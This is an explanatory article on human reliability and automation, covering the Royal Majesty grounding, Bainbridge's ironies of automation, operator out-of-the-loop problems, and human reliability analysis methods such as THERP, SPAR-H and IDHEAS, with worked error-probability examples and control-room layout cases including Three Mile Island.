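# Human reliability and the layout of autonomous systems: operator error, over-reliance and handover

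## What are human reliability and automation, and what counts as layout?

Human reliability is the likelihood that a person correctly does a task that a system depends on. Automation is the use of a machine for work that a person used to do or could do, such as holding a ship on course or steering a car along a motorway. Human reliability matters in automated systems when someone still has to watch the machine and step in when it fails, as in nuclear plants, ships, airliners and a growing number of cars. The errors these operators make depend a good deal on how designers have laid out the work. Engineers express human reliability as a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task on one occasion. This probability varies with the conditions the person works in.

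One ordinary layout decision is where to put the screen that shows what the automation is doing. If the screen is in the operator's normal view, a glance is enough. If it is in another room, the operator has to get up to read it, so they check it less often and rely on memory or a nearer display in between. This leads to operator errors and also hides the machine's errors, because the sign that something has gone wrong is on a screen nobody is looking at.

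The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on the night of 10 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board, partly because of a decision like this. Its autopilot steered along a programmed track using positions from a satellite navigation (GPS) receiver. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reconstructs the voyage. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating position from speed and heading alone, with no correction for wind or current. The autopilot's software did not check for this change. The ship drifted slowly west for the rest of the voyage, which lasted more than 34 hours, while the map on the bridge console showed it on its track. It hit a shoal about 17 miles from where the officers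 thought they were. Nobody was hurt, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The receiver sounded an alarm for one second and showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on its screen, in very small characters, to indicate that it was on dead reckoning and had no valid satellite position. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch could sit for most of his shift. The Board concluded that the distance probably kept the officers from hearing the alarm or noticing the letters when they first appeared. The receiver also had a switch for a loud external alarm, which the installer never connected.

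The screen's distance explains how the officers missed the start of the fault, but not how they missed it for the next thirty hours. They plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, using coordinates from that same receiver. Between them they must have read its screen about thirty times, yet every one of them testified that he had not seen "SOL" on it. Laboratory work also suggests that position alone is not to blame. In *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, Singh et al. (1997) moved an automated task to the centre of the display, and people still missed its failures.

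### Three senses of layout

Layout, in the broad sense relevant to operator error, covers the placement of equipment and people, the arrangement of displays and controls, and the division of tasks between person and machine. The Royal Majesty had problems with all three.

Placement is the most literal kind of layout. It covers which room the receiver is in, where the officer sits, and how far apart they are. It mattered to the machine's failure as well as the officers', because the antenna cable ran openly through an area where people sometimes walked, though the Board could not establish whether anyone had tripped over it. The arrangement of displays and controls is finer-grained, and includes the size of the letters "DR", the length of the alarm, and which facts appear on the console and which appear only on the receiver.

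The division of tasks is also part of the layout, though it doesn't appear on a plan of the bridge. The autopilot steered and corrected for wind and current, and the officers had to check that it was doing so. Human-factors engineers use the term "function allocation" for deciding who does what. It is hard to separate from the other two. Giving the steering to the autopilot made the receiver's status worth knowing at every moment, but it also removed the officers' ordinary reason for checking it.

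### What "operator error" names

Psychologists sort errors by where they arise. In a slip, someone has a sound plan but carries it out wrongly, for example by pressing the button next to the one they meant to press. In a lapse, they forget a step. In a mistake, they do what they intended, but the plan itself is wrong. On the evening the Royal Majesty ran aground, for example, its chief officer picked up a radar target when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and he assumed it was that buoy. Glare on the water kept him from confirming it by eye. He did what he meant to do, but the target was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west.

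Analysts also sort errors by their outward form, into omissions and wrong actions, or commissions. The second officer, who had the watch when the ship grounded, made an omission by never checking the ship's Loran-C receiver, an older radio navigation set that showed the correct position at the grounding site. His wrong action was to switch the radar from a 12-mile to a 6-mile range at the start of his watch. On the longer range he would have seen Nantucket. The terms have a narrower meaning in work with automation. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a 2026 review, defines an omission as missing a problem because the automation raised no alert, and a commission as following a wrong instruction from the automation.

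None of these labels explains an error, least of all "operator error". The officers on the Royal Majesty trusted an alarm that was supposed to sound if the position data went bad. The alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. Once the GPS receiver had switched to dead reckoning, both positions were calculated from the same speed and heading inputs, so they agreed almost perfectly and the alarm stayed silent. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had programmed it to flag its data as invalid in this mode and assumed that any connected device would read the flag. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a failed receiver to send blank or frozen positions, so it did not program the autopilot to read the flag. The officers made an error in relying on the alarm, but the flaw behind that error had been there since the bridge was installed.

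Estimates of how common this is depend on who makes them. The National Transportation Safety Board cites a study of 100 marine casualties in which poor human-factors design of the equipment was a partial cause of one-third, and inadequate knowledge of the equipment contributed to 35 percent. Those shares depend on the analysts' judgement of what good design would have looked like. Design also does not account for everything people do. When the ship's master telephoned to ask whether the second officer had seen the next buoy, the officer said he had, although he had not, and a different bridge layout would not excuse that answer.

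### Supervisory control and the out-of-the-loop problem

A watch officer on an automated bridge does little steering. He plans the route, enters it into the computer, watches the computer carry it out, intervenes if something goes wrong, and learns lessons for the next voyage. Engineers call this supervisory control.

A supervisor needs situation awareness, which is a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Displays support this awareness, but it is in the supervisor's mind and does not pass automatically to another person. The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* (2025) describes a case in which alarms for a GPS fault were sounding during a change of watch at two in the morning, while the electronic chart and one radar continued by dead reckoning. The officer going off duty knew the cause and assumed that his relief did too. Even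 a loud alarm, which the Royal Majesty lacked, therefore does not guarantee situation awareness.

Someone who steers by hand is inside a loop of sensing, deciding, acting and seeing the result. Automation can take the person out of that loop. The out-of-the-loop problem is the resulting loss of awareness and skill, which makes the supervisor slow or wrong when the machine fails. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley et al. automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored expertise. When the program failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide. The researchers thought people most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

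More recent experiments are consistent with this. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 people controlled simulated air traffic. For half, the automation separated conflicting aircraft by itself. For the rest, it only highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the person had to judge whether they would conflict and then act. Both versions missed the same six conflicts out of thirty, and the people with the more capable automation were slower to resolve them. A working autopilot fails far less often than one time in five, so the experiment was probably an easier test of a supervisor than real supervision is.

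Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, asked 12 volunteers to judge the actions of a simulated autopilot, which came 8 to 92 seconds apart. They reacted more slowly after longer gaps. The sample is tiny, but the effect appeared after about a minute of waiting, whereas a watch on the Royal Majesty lasted four hours.

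Mica Endsley, who also led the 1995 experiment, named the general pattern the automation conundrum in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). The more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less aware its operators are and the less likely they are to be able to take over when needed.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983). The paper is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

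Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and tries to remove him. But designers also make errors, and she thought these could be a major source of operating problems. She had no figures, because the people who had collected them found them hard to interpret and were reluctant to publish. The designer can also automate only what he knows how to automate. The machine does the easy, regular work, and the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, which usually includes taking over when the process behaves abnormally.

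Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. The experienced operator knows when to adjust and by how much, but this skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent a long time watching a screen may now perform like a novice. He will also struggle to tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from his own clumsiness. If someone has to take over, something is probably already wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

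Operators also lose knowledge they rarely use. They come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. In aviation, a senior pilot called the later generation "children of the magenta line", after the computer-drawn course line on their displays, according to *Flight rules for clinical AI*, a 2026 article on what medicine can learn from flying. These pilots followed the line and lacked the confidence to fly without it.

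The supervisor also lacks an up-to-date sense of the process. Operators who ran a plant manually would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called on in an emergency doesn't have that time and has to act on minimum information.

Vigilance studies have found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An alarm therefore has to monitor the source, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The traditional way to keep operators attentive is to make them keep a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are". Twelve years later, the officers of the Royal Majesty did this every hour.

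The most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a human operator to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

The paper has few measurements of its own, and it does not argue against automation. Bainbridge cited simulator work in which people did better by hand on a single control loop but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit. For failures that develop within seconds, as in a pressurised-water reactor, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. For slower failures, she suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that was ruled out. Operators at one plant she knew of already took manual control themselves on night shifts, unless managers were present.

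Her remedy survives in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration has issued several notices stressing that pilots must keep up their manual flying and stay mentally "in the loop" (*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, 2026). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies her diagnosis to people who oversee AI agents. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply it to their own profession, human factors, whose standard remedies of training, procedures, design and automation can also make a problem worse.

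### Who has to watch the road

Cars have brought supervisory control to people with no professional training in it. SAE International, an engineering association, defines the usual terms in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (everywhere, in all conditions a typical driver could manage). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for operator error.

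At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time because the system cannot recognise or respond to some events. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does all of the driving within set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person need not watch the road, but must respond to a request to take over, and to an obvious mechanical failure, such as broken suspension, even without a request. At Level 4, the person is a passenger while the system is on. The car may still prompt the passenger to resume driving, for example when the motorway ends, but if the passenger is asleep, it brings itself to a safe stop.

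Level 2 therefore depends on the driver staying watchful through long uneventful periods, which Bainbridge thought impossible, and Level 3 depends on the driver taking over suddenly, which she thought hardest. The levels describe the role the manufacturer designed for the person, whatever the person actually does, so a driver who has stopped watching the road is still the driver under the SAE definitions.

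## How is the chance of an operator error estimated?

To assess the risk of a nuclear plant, engineers start from the chances that pumps, valves and power supplies fail, and calculate how often some combination of failures would damage the reactor. Operators also start pumps and close valves, so the engineers need the probability of operator errors too. Human reliability analysis is the family of methods for finding the errors people might make in a system and estimating how likely each one is. It developed in the nuclear industry from the early 1970s. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a report by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), puts the number of methods worldwide at about fifty.

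Human error accounts for a large share of accidents, though the figure depends on what the analyst counts as error. *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) cites industry data attributing 51 percent of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984 to human performance. The share would be higher if it included the design and manufacturing faults behind many of the remaining events.

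Most of the fifty methods take their numbers from one of them, THERP, which dates from 1983. SPAR-H is a simplified version of THERP that is quicker to use, and IDHEAS is the NRC's recent attempt to build a new method from better data.

### Taking a task apart with THERP

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote the handbook for the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which consists largely of tables of error probabilities. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) shows how to use THERP on an example in which a small leak has opened in a reactor's cooling system. About an hour later, the operators are following an emergency procedure to cool the plant down and switch its pumps to a new source of water.

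The analyst visits the plant and has an operator talk through the procedure at the panels, asking questions at each step until the analyst could nearly do the job. This clarifies what the written procedure leaves vague. At the plant in the example, to "verify" a valve means to check it and move it if it is in the wrong position.

The next step is the task analysis, in which the analyst breaks the procedure into small actions and lists the errors an operator could plausibly make in each. Many of these errors depend on the plant's layout. In the example, coloured tape marks off four valve switches on a panel, so Bell and Swain did not expect anyone to miss the group. But a similar switch is beside the fourth, so they listed the error of turning that one instead. In a ventilation room, four more switches are among dozens like them and nothing marks the group, so they listed a possible error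 for each of the four. For a valve that stands alone in a stairwell, the only error they listed was forgetting it.

The analyst then draws an event tree, a diagram that forks at every possible error, with success to the left and failure to the right. The control-room part of the example has 27 forks. Because any one error counts as a failure, the analyst only has to calculate the probability of the path with no errors, which is the product of the 27 success probabilities.

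The values come from the handbook's tables. An operator who follows a long written procedure with no boxes to tick forgets a given step with probability 0.01. The chance of misreading a number is 0.006 on a chart recorder, 0.003 on a dial and 0.001 on a digital display, and the chance of picking the wrong switch from a row of similar ones is 0.003. Most of the values have an error factor of 3, which means that the listed value is a median and that, by expert judgment, 90 percent of cases lie between a third of it and three times it.

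Multiplying the chances of success at the 27 forks gives a chance of about 0.90 that the operator makes no mistake. One person working alone would therefore make at least one error about one time in ten, even though no single error on the tree has a chance above one in a hundred.

These values hold for experienced staff on an ordinary day, so the analyst has to adjust them for conditions such as stress, which are called performance shaping factors. Bell and Swain judged that operators in an emergency would be under moderately high stress. At that level, the handbook doubles the error probability for step-by-step work and multiplies it by five for work that needs continuous monitoring or decisions.

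The effect is easiest to follow on the smaller tree for the work outside the control room, which has four forks. The supervisor may forget to order the work, and the operator may forget any of three groups of valves on three different floors. If each error has a probability of 0.01, the chance of at least one is about 0.04. Stress doubles all four probabilities. The protective clothing the operator has to wear is hot and isolating, which doubles the three valve probabilities again. The supervisor's error now has a probability of 0.02 and each valve error 0.04, so the chance of at least one error is about 0.13. Bell and Swain acknowledged that other analysts might find this repeated doubling too pessimistic.

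The last step is to estimate recovery, the chance that someone catches the error in time. A colleague may notice it, or the procedure may call for a second check at the end. The probability of an uncorrected error is the probability of making it times the probability that nobody catches it in time. Analysts usually leave this step until they know which errors matter to the plant's overall risk, since an error that makes little difference even without recovery needs no more work. They find out which errors matter by changing an error's probability and seeing how much the overall risk changes.

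### Why a second checker adds less than expected

When one operator in a control room makes an error, a second operator is more likely to make it too, because both look at the same display, had the same training, and tend to assume that the other is right. If each makes a certain error one time in a hundred, both will make it one time in ten thousand only if their errors are independent. Multiplying the two chances therefore overstates how much a second checker improves safety.

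THERP has five levels of this dependence, each with a formula. In the table, N is the chance that the second person errs when working alone, and the worked values use 0.01 for each person.

| Dependence | Chance that the second person errs, given that the first has | For N = 0.01 | Chance that both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
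| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The handbook recommends assuming high dependence between two reactor operators, and low to moderate dependence between them and their supervisor. The second operator therefore halves the error rate, from 0.01 to about 0.005. If the supervisor also checks, at moderate dependence, the rate falls to roughly 0.0008, compared with one in a million if all three people were independent.

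The formulas also set a minimum for the result. Under high dependence, the second operator would have a 0.5 chance of repeating the first operator's error even if they never erred alone (N = 0). More training for the checker therefore hardly helps. Making the checker less dependent on the first person does help, for example by having them read a different instrument. On the Royal Majesty, the Loran-C receiver could have served as that instrument.

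Analysts choose the level of dependence by judgement, and Bell and Swain said there are no cut-and-dried rules for it, yet the choice can matter more than any number in the tables. The Royal Majesty's officers read the GPS screen about thirty times without seeing "SOL". Suppose they had an even chance of missing it on each reading, taken alone. If the readings were independent, the officers would miss it all thirty times in about one voyage in a billion. At THERP's high level of dependence, they would do so in about one voyage in 8,000, which is still hard to believe. The thirty misses are plausible only as something close to one error that the officers kept repeating because each of them expected to find what the last one had found.

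### SPAR-H: a starting value and eight multipliers

A full THERP analysis takes a lot of training and time. In the 1990s, Idaho National Laboratory developed a faster method for the NRC, now called SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis). It divides activity into only two kinds, diagnosis and action, so the analyst does not need to look up each small step. Diagnosis covers any thinking, from interpreting alarms to deciding to act. The starting error probability is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action.

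The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a fixed multiplier, and a factor that makes no particular difference gets a 1. The basic formula is:

error probability = starting value × the product of the eight multipliers

Multiplying can produce a probability above 1, which is impossible. When three or more factors are negative (that is, have multipliers above 1), the 2005 manual therefore has the analyst use a corrected formula, in which N is the starting value and P the product of the multipliers:

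error probability = (N × P) / (N × (P − 1) + 1)

Take a diagnosis under high stress (multiplier 2) and moderate complexity (multiplier 2), with the other factors normal except for the interface. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, list the interface multipliers, which give these results:

| Interface | Multiplier | Product of all factors | Estimated error probability |
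|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Nominal | 1 | 4 | 0.04 |
| Poor | 10 | 40 | 0.29 |
| Missing or misleading | 50 | 200 | 0.67 |

With a good interface, only two factors are negative, so the basic formula applies. A poor interface adds a third, so the correction applies and lowers the estimated chance of error from 0.4 to 0.29. On these numbers, a crew facing the same problem is about fourteen times as likely to make an error with the poor interface as with the good one.

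SPAR-H's multipliers have mixed origins. The 2 for high stress comes directly from THERP. The 2 for moderate complexity is based on THERP's figures for alarms that sound together, where the error probability is 0.001 for three alarms and 0.002 for four. The 10 for a poor interface comes from THERP's values for valves that workers operate by hand out in the plant, where an unclear label raises the error probability from 0.001 to 0.01. An analyst who rates a confusing computer screen as "poor" therefore applies a multiplier derived from valve labels. SPAR-H's developers chose the 0.5 for a good interface by expert judgement, without supporting data, and kept it modest to avoid giving too much credit for good design.

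The developers have also changed the multipliers. In the 1995 version, the multiplier for a poor interface was 5 in an old plant, 3 in a refitted one and 2 in a new one. Using 5 instead of 10 would lower the estimate in the table from 0.29 to about 0.17.

The correction applies only when there are three or more negative factors, so adding a factor can lower the estimated chance of error. For a diagnosis with a poor interface (10) and barely enough time (also 10), the basic formula gives 0.01 × 100, or certain failure. If the crew is also under high stress, the correction applies and the estimate falls to 0.67. It is implausible that stress would make the crew more reliable, which is a reason to treat SPAR-H's high values as a general warning rather than a measurement.

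The estimate also depends heavily on how the analyst fills in the worksheet. In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) tell analysts to rate only the factors that drive performance in the case being assessed and to leave the rest at 1. They also warn against counting one difficulty twice. In the example, if the crew is under stress only because the problem is complex, stress should stay at 1. The estimates then become 0.01 with the good interface and 0.2 with the poor one.

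### What IDHEAS changed

NRC staff came to see the weak data behind such methods as a practical problem. According to Xing and colleagues, the uncertainties are sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of the regulator's decisions. Their response was IDHEAS, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022) describe the version for everyday use in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*.

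IDHEAS replaces SPAR-H's two kinds of activity with five: detecting information, understanding it, deciding, acting, and coordinating between teams. It has twenty performance shaping factors (IDHEAS calls them performance influencing factors), and they do not all work in the same way. Three of them set the base probability of an error: how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The other seventeen, which include the interface, noise, staffing and mental fatigue, adjust that base. For each way of failing, the formula is:

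error probability = [1 − (1 − B1)(1 − B2)(1 − B3)] × [1 + (W1 − 1) + (W2 − 1) + …] / Re

The Bs are the base probabilities from the first three factors, the Ws are the weights of whichever of the other seventeen apply, and Re is a credit for recovery. The first bracket is the chance that at least one of three independent causes produces an error. In the second bracket, the effects of the adjusting factors add up, whereas in SPAR-H they multiply. Suppose the base probability is 0.01 and two adjusting factors have weights of 2 and 10. IDHEAS raises the estimate elevenfold, to 0.11, whereas multiplying the weights would raise it twentyfold, to 0.2. The analyst separately works out the chance that the crew runs out of time and combines it with the chance of error.

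The data come from nuclear operations and simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments, and, where there was nothing better, expert judgement. Xing and colleagues sorted them into 27 tables. Twenty cover one factor each, and others give the lowest recorded error rates, the combined effects of factors, and cases of dependence and recovery. The data are much broader than THERP's, but applying error rates from laboratory tasks and other industries to control rooms is still a problem, as it was in 1983.

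The form of the equation is also open to question. The NRC asked Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine it. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, reviewed the older methods and interviewed eight people who had developed or studied them. None of the methods they discussed separates base factors from adjusting ones as IDHEAS does. The developers had no strong views on whether to add or multiply the factors' effects, and mostly said they multiplied because earlier methods had. The few papers on the question support adding. Most developers also thought the factors influence one another, though nearly all the methods treat them as independent. Baweja and colleagues concluded that the evidence neither supports the split in IDHEAS nor rules it out, and recommended experiments that vary three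 factors at a time.

### Checking the estimates against crews

Estimates can be tested against what operators do in a simulator, but good crews seldom fail, so a useful test needs many runs. If fourteen crews run the same scenario and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Supporting an estimate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and licensed crews have limited time for simulator runs.

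The largest attempt to test such estimates is the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study, which ran in three phases. The NRC (2011) published the second phase jointly with the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, whose research simulator the study used. Teams of analysts from several countries, most of them using different methods, received descriptions of simulated accidents and predicted how likely crews were to fail at particular actions, and why. The organisers then compared these predictions with what licensed crews had done in the simulator. There were too few crews to test the lower probabilities, but the organisers could still check the predicted reasons for failure against the parts of each scenario that gave crews trouble.

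No method was clearly the best. For some actions the estimates differed by a factor of ten or more, and much of the difference came from how well each team had understood what the crews would be facing, before looking up any numbers. Most methods were used by only one team, though, so a poor estimate could have come from either the method or the way the team applied it. A later US study, with crews on a plant's training simulator, therefore had more than one team use the same method. Teams using the same method still disagreed about the probabilities and the reasons behind them.

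Rasmussen and Laumann (2014), in *The Suitability of the SPAR-H "Ergonomics/HMI" PSF in a Computerized Control Room*, interviewed five analysts while adapting SPAR-H for the oil and gas industry. Several said they often disagreed with colleagues about which factors applied. One had assessed a control room whose interface was good overall, but one piece of information that mattered in his scenario could have been clearer. He did not know whether to rate the interface "good" or "poor". In the worked example above, the estimated chance of error is 0.02 with a "good" rating and 0.29 with a "poor" one.

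### How far the numbers deserve trust

The oldest objection is that the numbers are largely judgement, as Bell and Swain themselves acknowledged. Most of the handbook's values are extrapolated from similar work outside nuclear plants, and the uncertainty ranges are subjective. They defended the values as the best available and told analysts to use better data wherever they could find it. Boring and Blackman say that SPAR-H does not guarantee valid probabilities, and they repeat the NRC's advice to check results against the plant's history and the opinion of people who know the work. In their view it is still useful for sorting and comparing the human contributions to risk. That defence is reasonable when one analyst compares two designs and rates both in the same way, but it is much weaker when a decision depends on whether a single figure falls above or below a limit, since a colleague might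 have come up with a figure ten times as large.

The methods also handle some errors better than others. THERP's tables mostly cover people who follow a procedure and skip a step or turn the wrong switch. In the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, as Forester and colleagues describe them, the operators misunderstood the state of the reactor and disbelieved instruments that contradicted them. Their actions made sense given what they believed. For this kind of error, THERP has a curve for the chance that a crew fails to diagnose the problem in a given time. That chance is 0.1 at 20 minutes, 0.01 at 30 minutes and 0.001 at an hour. SPAR-H takes its starting value for diagnosis from the 30-minute point. But if a crew firmly believes a wrong diagnosis and a display seems to confirm it, another half hour won't necessarily reduce the chance of failure tenfold. Newer methods such as ATHEANA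 (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) have the analyst search for conditions that would make the wrong action look right. They need much more expertise, which makes them harder to apply consistently.

SPAR-H has a single, cruder interface factor that covers panel layout, labels, alarms, software and anything else an analyst would call ergonomics. Rasmussen and Laumann objected that it has only one level between "nominal" and "missing or misleading". They wanted at least one more, and they wanted the worst rating to mean certain failure, since some interfaces make success impossible. But they noted that analysts disagree more when they have more levels to choose from. They had expected working conditions such as noise and heat to belong in the factor, but in the research they reviewed, the effects on performance were smaller than SPAR-H's smallest multiplier for a negative effect, which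 is 2.

The values date from control rooms full of dials and switches, so they are harder to apply to computer screens. Boring (2014) pointed out in *Human Reliability Analysis for Digital Human-Machine Interfaces* that none of the methods commonly used in the US nuclear industry was designed for digital displays. THERP's table for checking a display has seven entries for analogue meters and one for digital indicators, of the kind used in 1983. On a computer, operators can also lose track of the right page among many, and software can fail in ways that paper procedures can't.

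The evidence suggests that the old values are too low for work with computer interfaces. Rasmussen and Laumann describe a review by Hickling and Bowie that collected error rates from 14 studies for 15 kinds of interaction with these interfaces, such as using a menu or an icon. The rates were 10 to 100 times as high as THERP's, even though the reviewers took the best results from each study. For whole tasks, which five studies covered, the rates were typically about 10 times as high. The reviewers concluded that SPAR-H is probably too optimistic about all work with computer interfaces. Their evidence on diagnosis is weaker because it comes mostly from the Halden crews, whose scenarios also had confusing plant faults, so it is hard to tell how much the interface contributed to the errors.

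IDHEAS partly answers these objections, because its data include work outside the nuclear industry and its developers can add new results to the tables. Its closest factor to automation is how well operators can see what a system and its controls are doing, which is rated separately from the quality of the screens. None of its twenty factors is the degree of automation, meaning how much of the task the machine does without the person, or how reliable the machine has been so far. Boring had already named the loss of vigilance during automated actions as something the methods needed to cover. An analyst who used IDHEAS on the Royal Majesty could rate the small letters on the screen, the distance to the chart room and the officers' fatigue, but would have to supply the number for how an autopilot that had always worked before affected those officers.

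## How does the arrangement of displays and controls cause or prevent errors?

An operator who has correctly decided to start a pump can still reach for the wrong switch, turn the right switch the wrong way, or knock a switch by accident. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, the draft edition of the THERP handbook, traced these errors mainly to panels whose switches look alike, move against operators' habits, or lack guards.

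### Similar switches side by side

According to the handbook, an operator choosing among identical switches that only their labels tell apart picks the wrong one with probability 0.003. The probability falls to 0.001 if the switches are grouped by function, and to 0.0005 if the panel has a mimic, a diagram of the pipework with each switch at the position of its valve. The final edition of 1983, from which Bell and Swain took their selection errors, kept these values and used the same three for picking the wrong display.

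Small chances like these add up over a procedure. For 20 independent selections, each with error probability p, the chance of at least one wrong choice is 1 − (1 − p)^20. The last column doubles p to allow for moderately high stress.

| What tells the switches apart | Chance of error in one selection | At least one error in 20 | At least one in 20, under stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.003 | 5.8% | 11% |
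| Functional groups | 0.001 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Diagram on the panel | 0.0005 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from grouping displays and controls, which can be done cheaply with coloured tape. Swain and Guttmann knew of many plants where operators had marked out the groups this way themselves, and of others where managers had forbidden it because of how it looked.

The handbook's range for the labels-only value is 0.001 to 0.01, which puts the chance of an error in 20 selections between 2 and 18 percent. The range for grouped switches overlaps the labels-only range. Because the figures are so rough, the order of the three rows matters more than the exact percentages.

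The table also leaves out recovery from errors. An operator who turns the wrong switch will often see that the expected reading has not changed, and reverse the action. But the lamps beside the switch are a weak safeguard. Older estimates reprinted in the handbook give a one in ten chance that an operator who reaches for the wrong valve switch will fail to notice that the valve is already in the position they want, and will change it anyway.

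People also confuse whole sets of equipment. Nuclear plants have duplicate safety systems, called trains, and many sites have two or more near-identical reactors. Staff worked on the wrong train or the wrong reactor so often that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission studied these errors. The study followed an incident discovered in April 1983 at Turkey Point in Florida, where an operator had meant to close steam valves on one set of lines to the backup feedwater pumps but had instead closed the valves supplying the two pumps that were available.

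Some control rooms for two reactors made this kind of confusion more likely because the second set of panels was a mirror image of the first. Even highly experienced operators told Swain and Guttmann that they had moments of confusion there.

### Distance between a control and its display

An operator can catch an error quickly only if the display that would reveal it is in view. Swain and Guttmann describe a reactor where the display needed for moving the control rods was so far to one side that the operator had to stand awkwardly to read it while working the control.

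Distance also discourages checking. Researchers at a Swedish plant mapped a reactor engineer's movements around the control room, once for 23 minutes and once for an eight-hour shift. They found that the layout required a lot of walking and that operators were somewhat reluctant to make all their checks on time. The Royal Majesty's officers had a similar reason not to go and check the GPS receiver.

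Operators who don't cross-check can be misled by a faulty instrument. Swain and Guttmann cite several reports of operators who took the wrong action because the pen on a chart recorder had stuck, sometimes when other displays would have shown what was really happening. They thought that the lack of functional grouping might partly explain these errors.

Small changes to a display can make a check much easier. On a plain dial, the chance of misjudging whether the pointer is within its acceptable range is 0.003. Marks at the limits reduce it to 0.001, the same as for a digital display, which people have to read digit by digit. Few plants bought dials with limit marks, so operators added their own in tape or grease pencil. Where managers banned tape and grease pencil, operators scratched fine lines that were hard to see, for which the handbook gives a value of 0.002.

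### Controls that move against expectation

In the United States, people expect flipping a switch up to turn something on, while in much of Europe they expect the opposite. Swain and Guttmann call such habits populational stereotypes, and violating them produces the largest layout effects in their handbook. An operator turns an ordinary control the wrong way with probability 0.0005. The probability rises to 0.05 if the control violates a strong stereotype, and to 0.5 if the operator is also under high stress.

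Swain and Guttmann thought training wouldn't solve this, because people under stress fall back on the older habit. The estimated error probability under high stress ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 and rests on judgement. The remedy is cheap if the designer applies it before building the panel. They estimated that redesigning such controls would cut errors by a factor of more than 10, compared with 2 to 10 for good design of displays and controls in general, but warned against adding these gains together.

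### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed to let out steam. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted.

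A light on the control panel was meant to show the operators the state of this valve. It went out when power to the valve's actuator was cut off, which showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Nothing on the panel measured whether it had closed, but the operators saw the light go out and believed that it had. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (Boring and Gertman, 2016) lists this light among the human contributions to the accident, since people had designed it.

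The drain tank that collected the escaping water also showed evidence of the leak. Its pressure and temperature rose until a safety disc burst about 15 minutes into the accident. But the tank's gauges were on the back of the seven-foot-high control panels, so the operators could not see them from where they were working. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, reported in 1979 that the designers had not thought out the arrangement of controls and indicators well.

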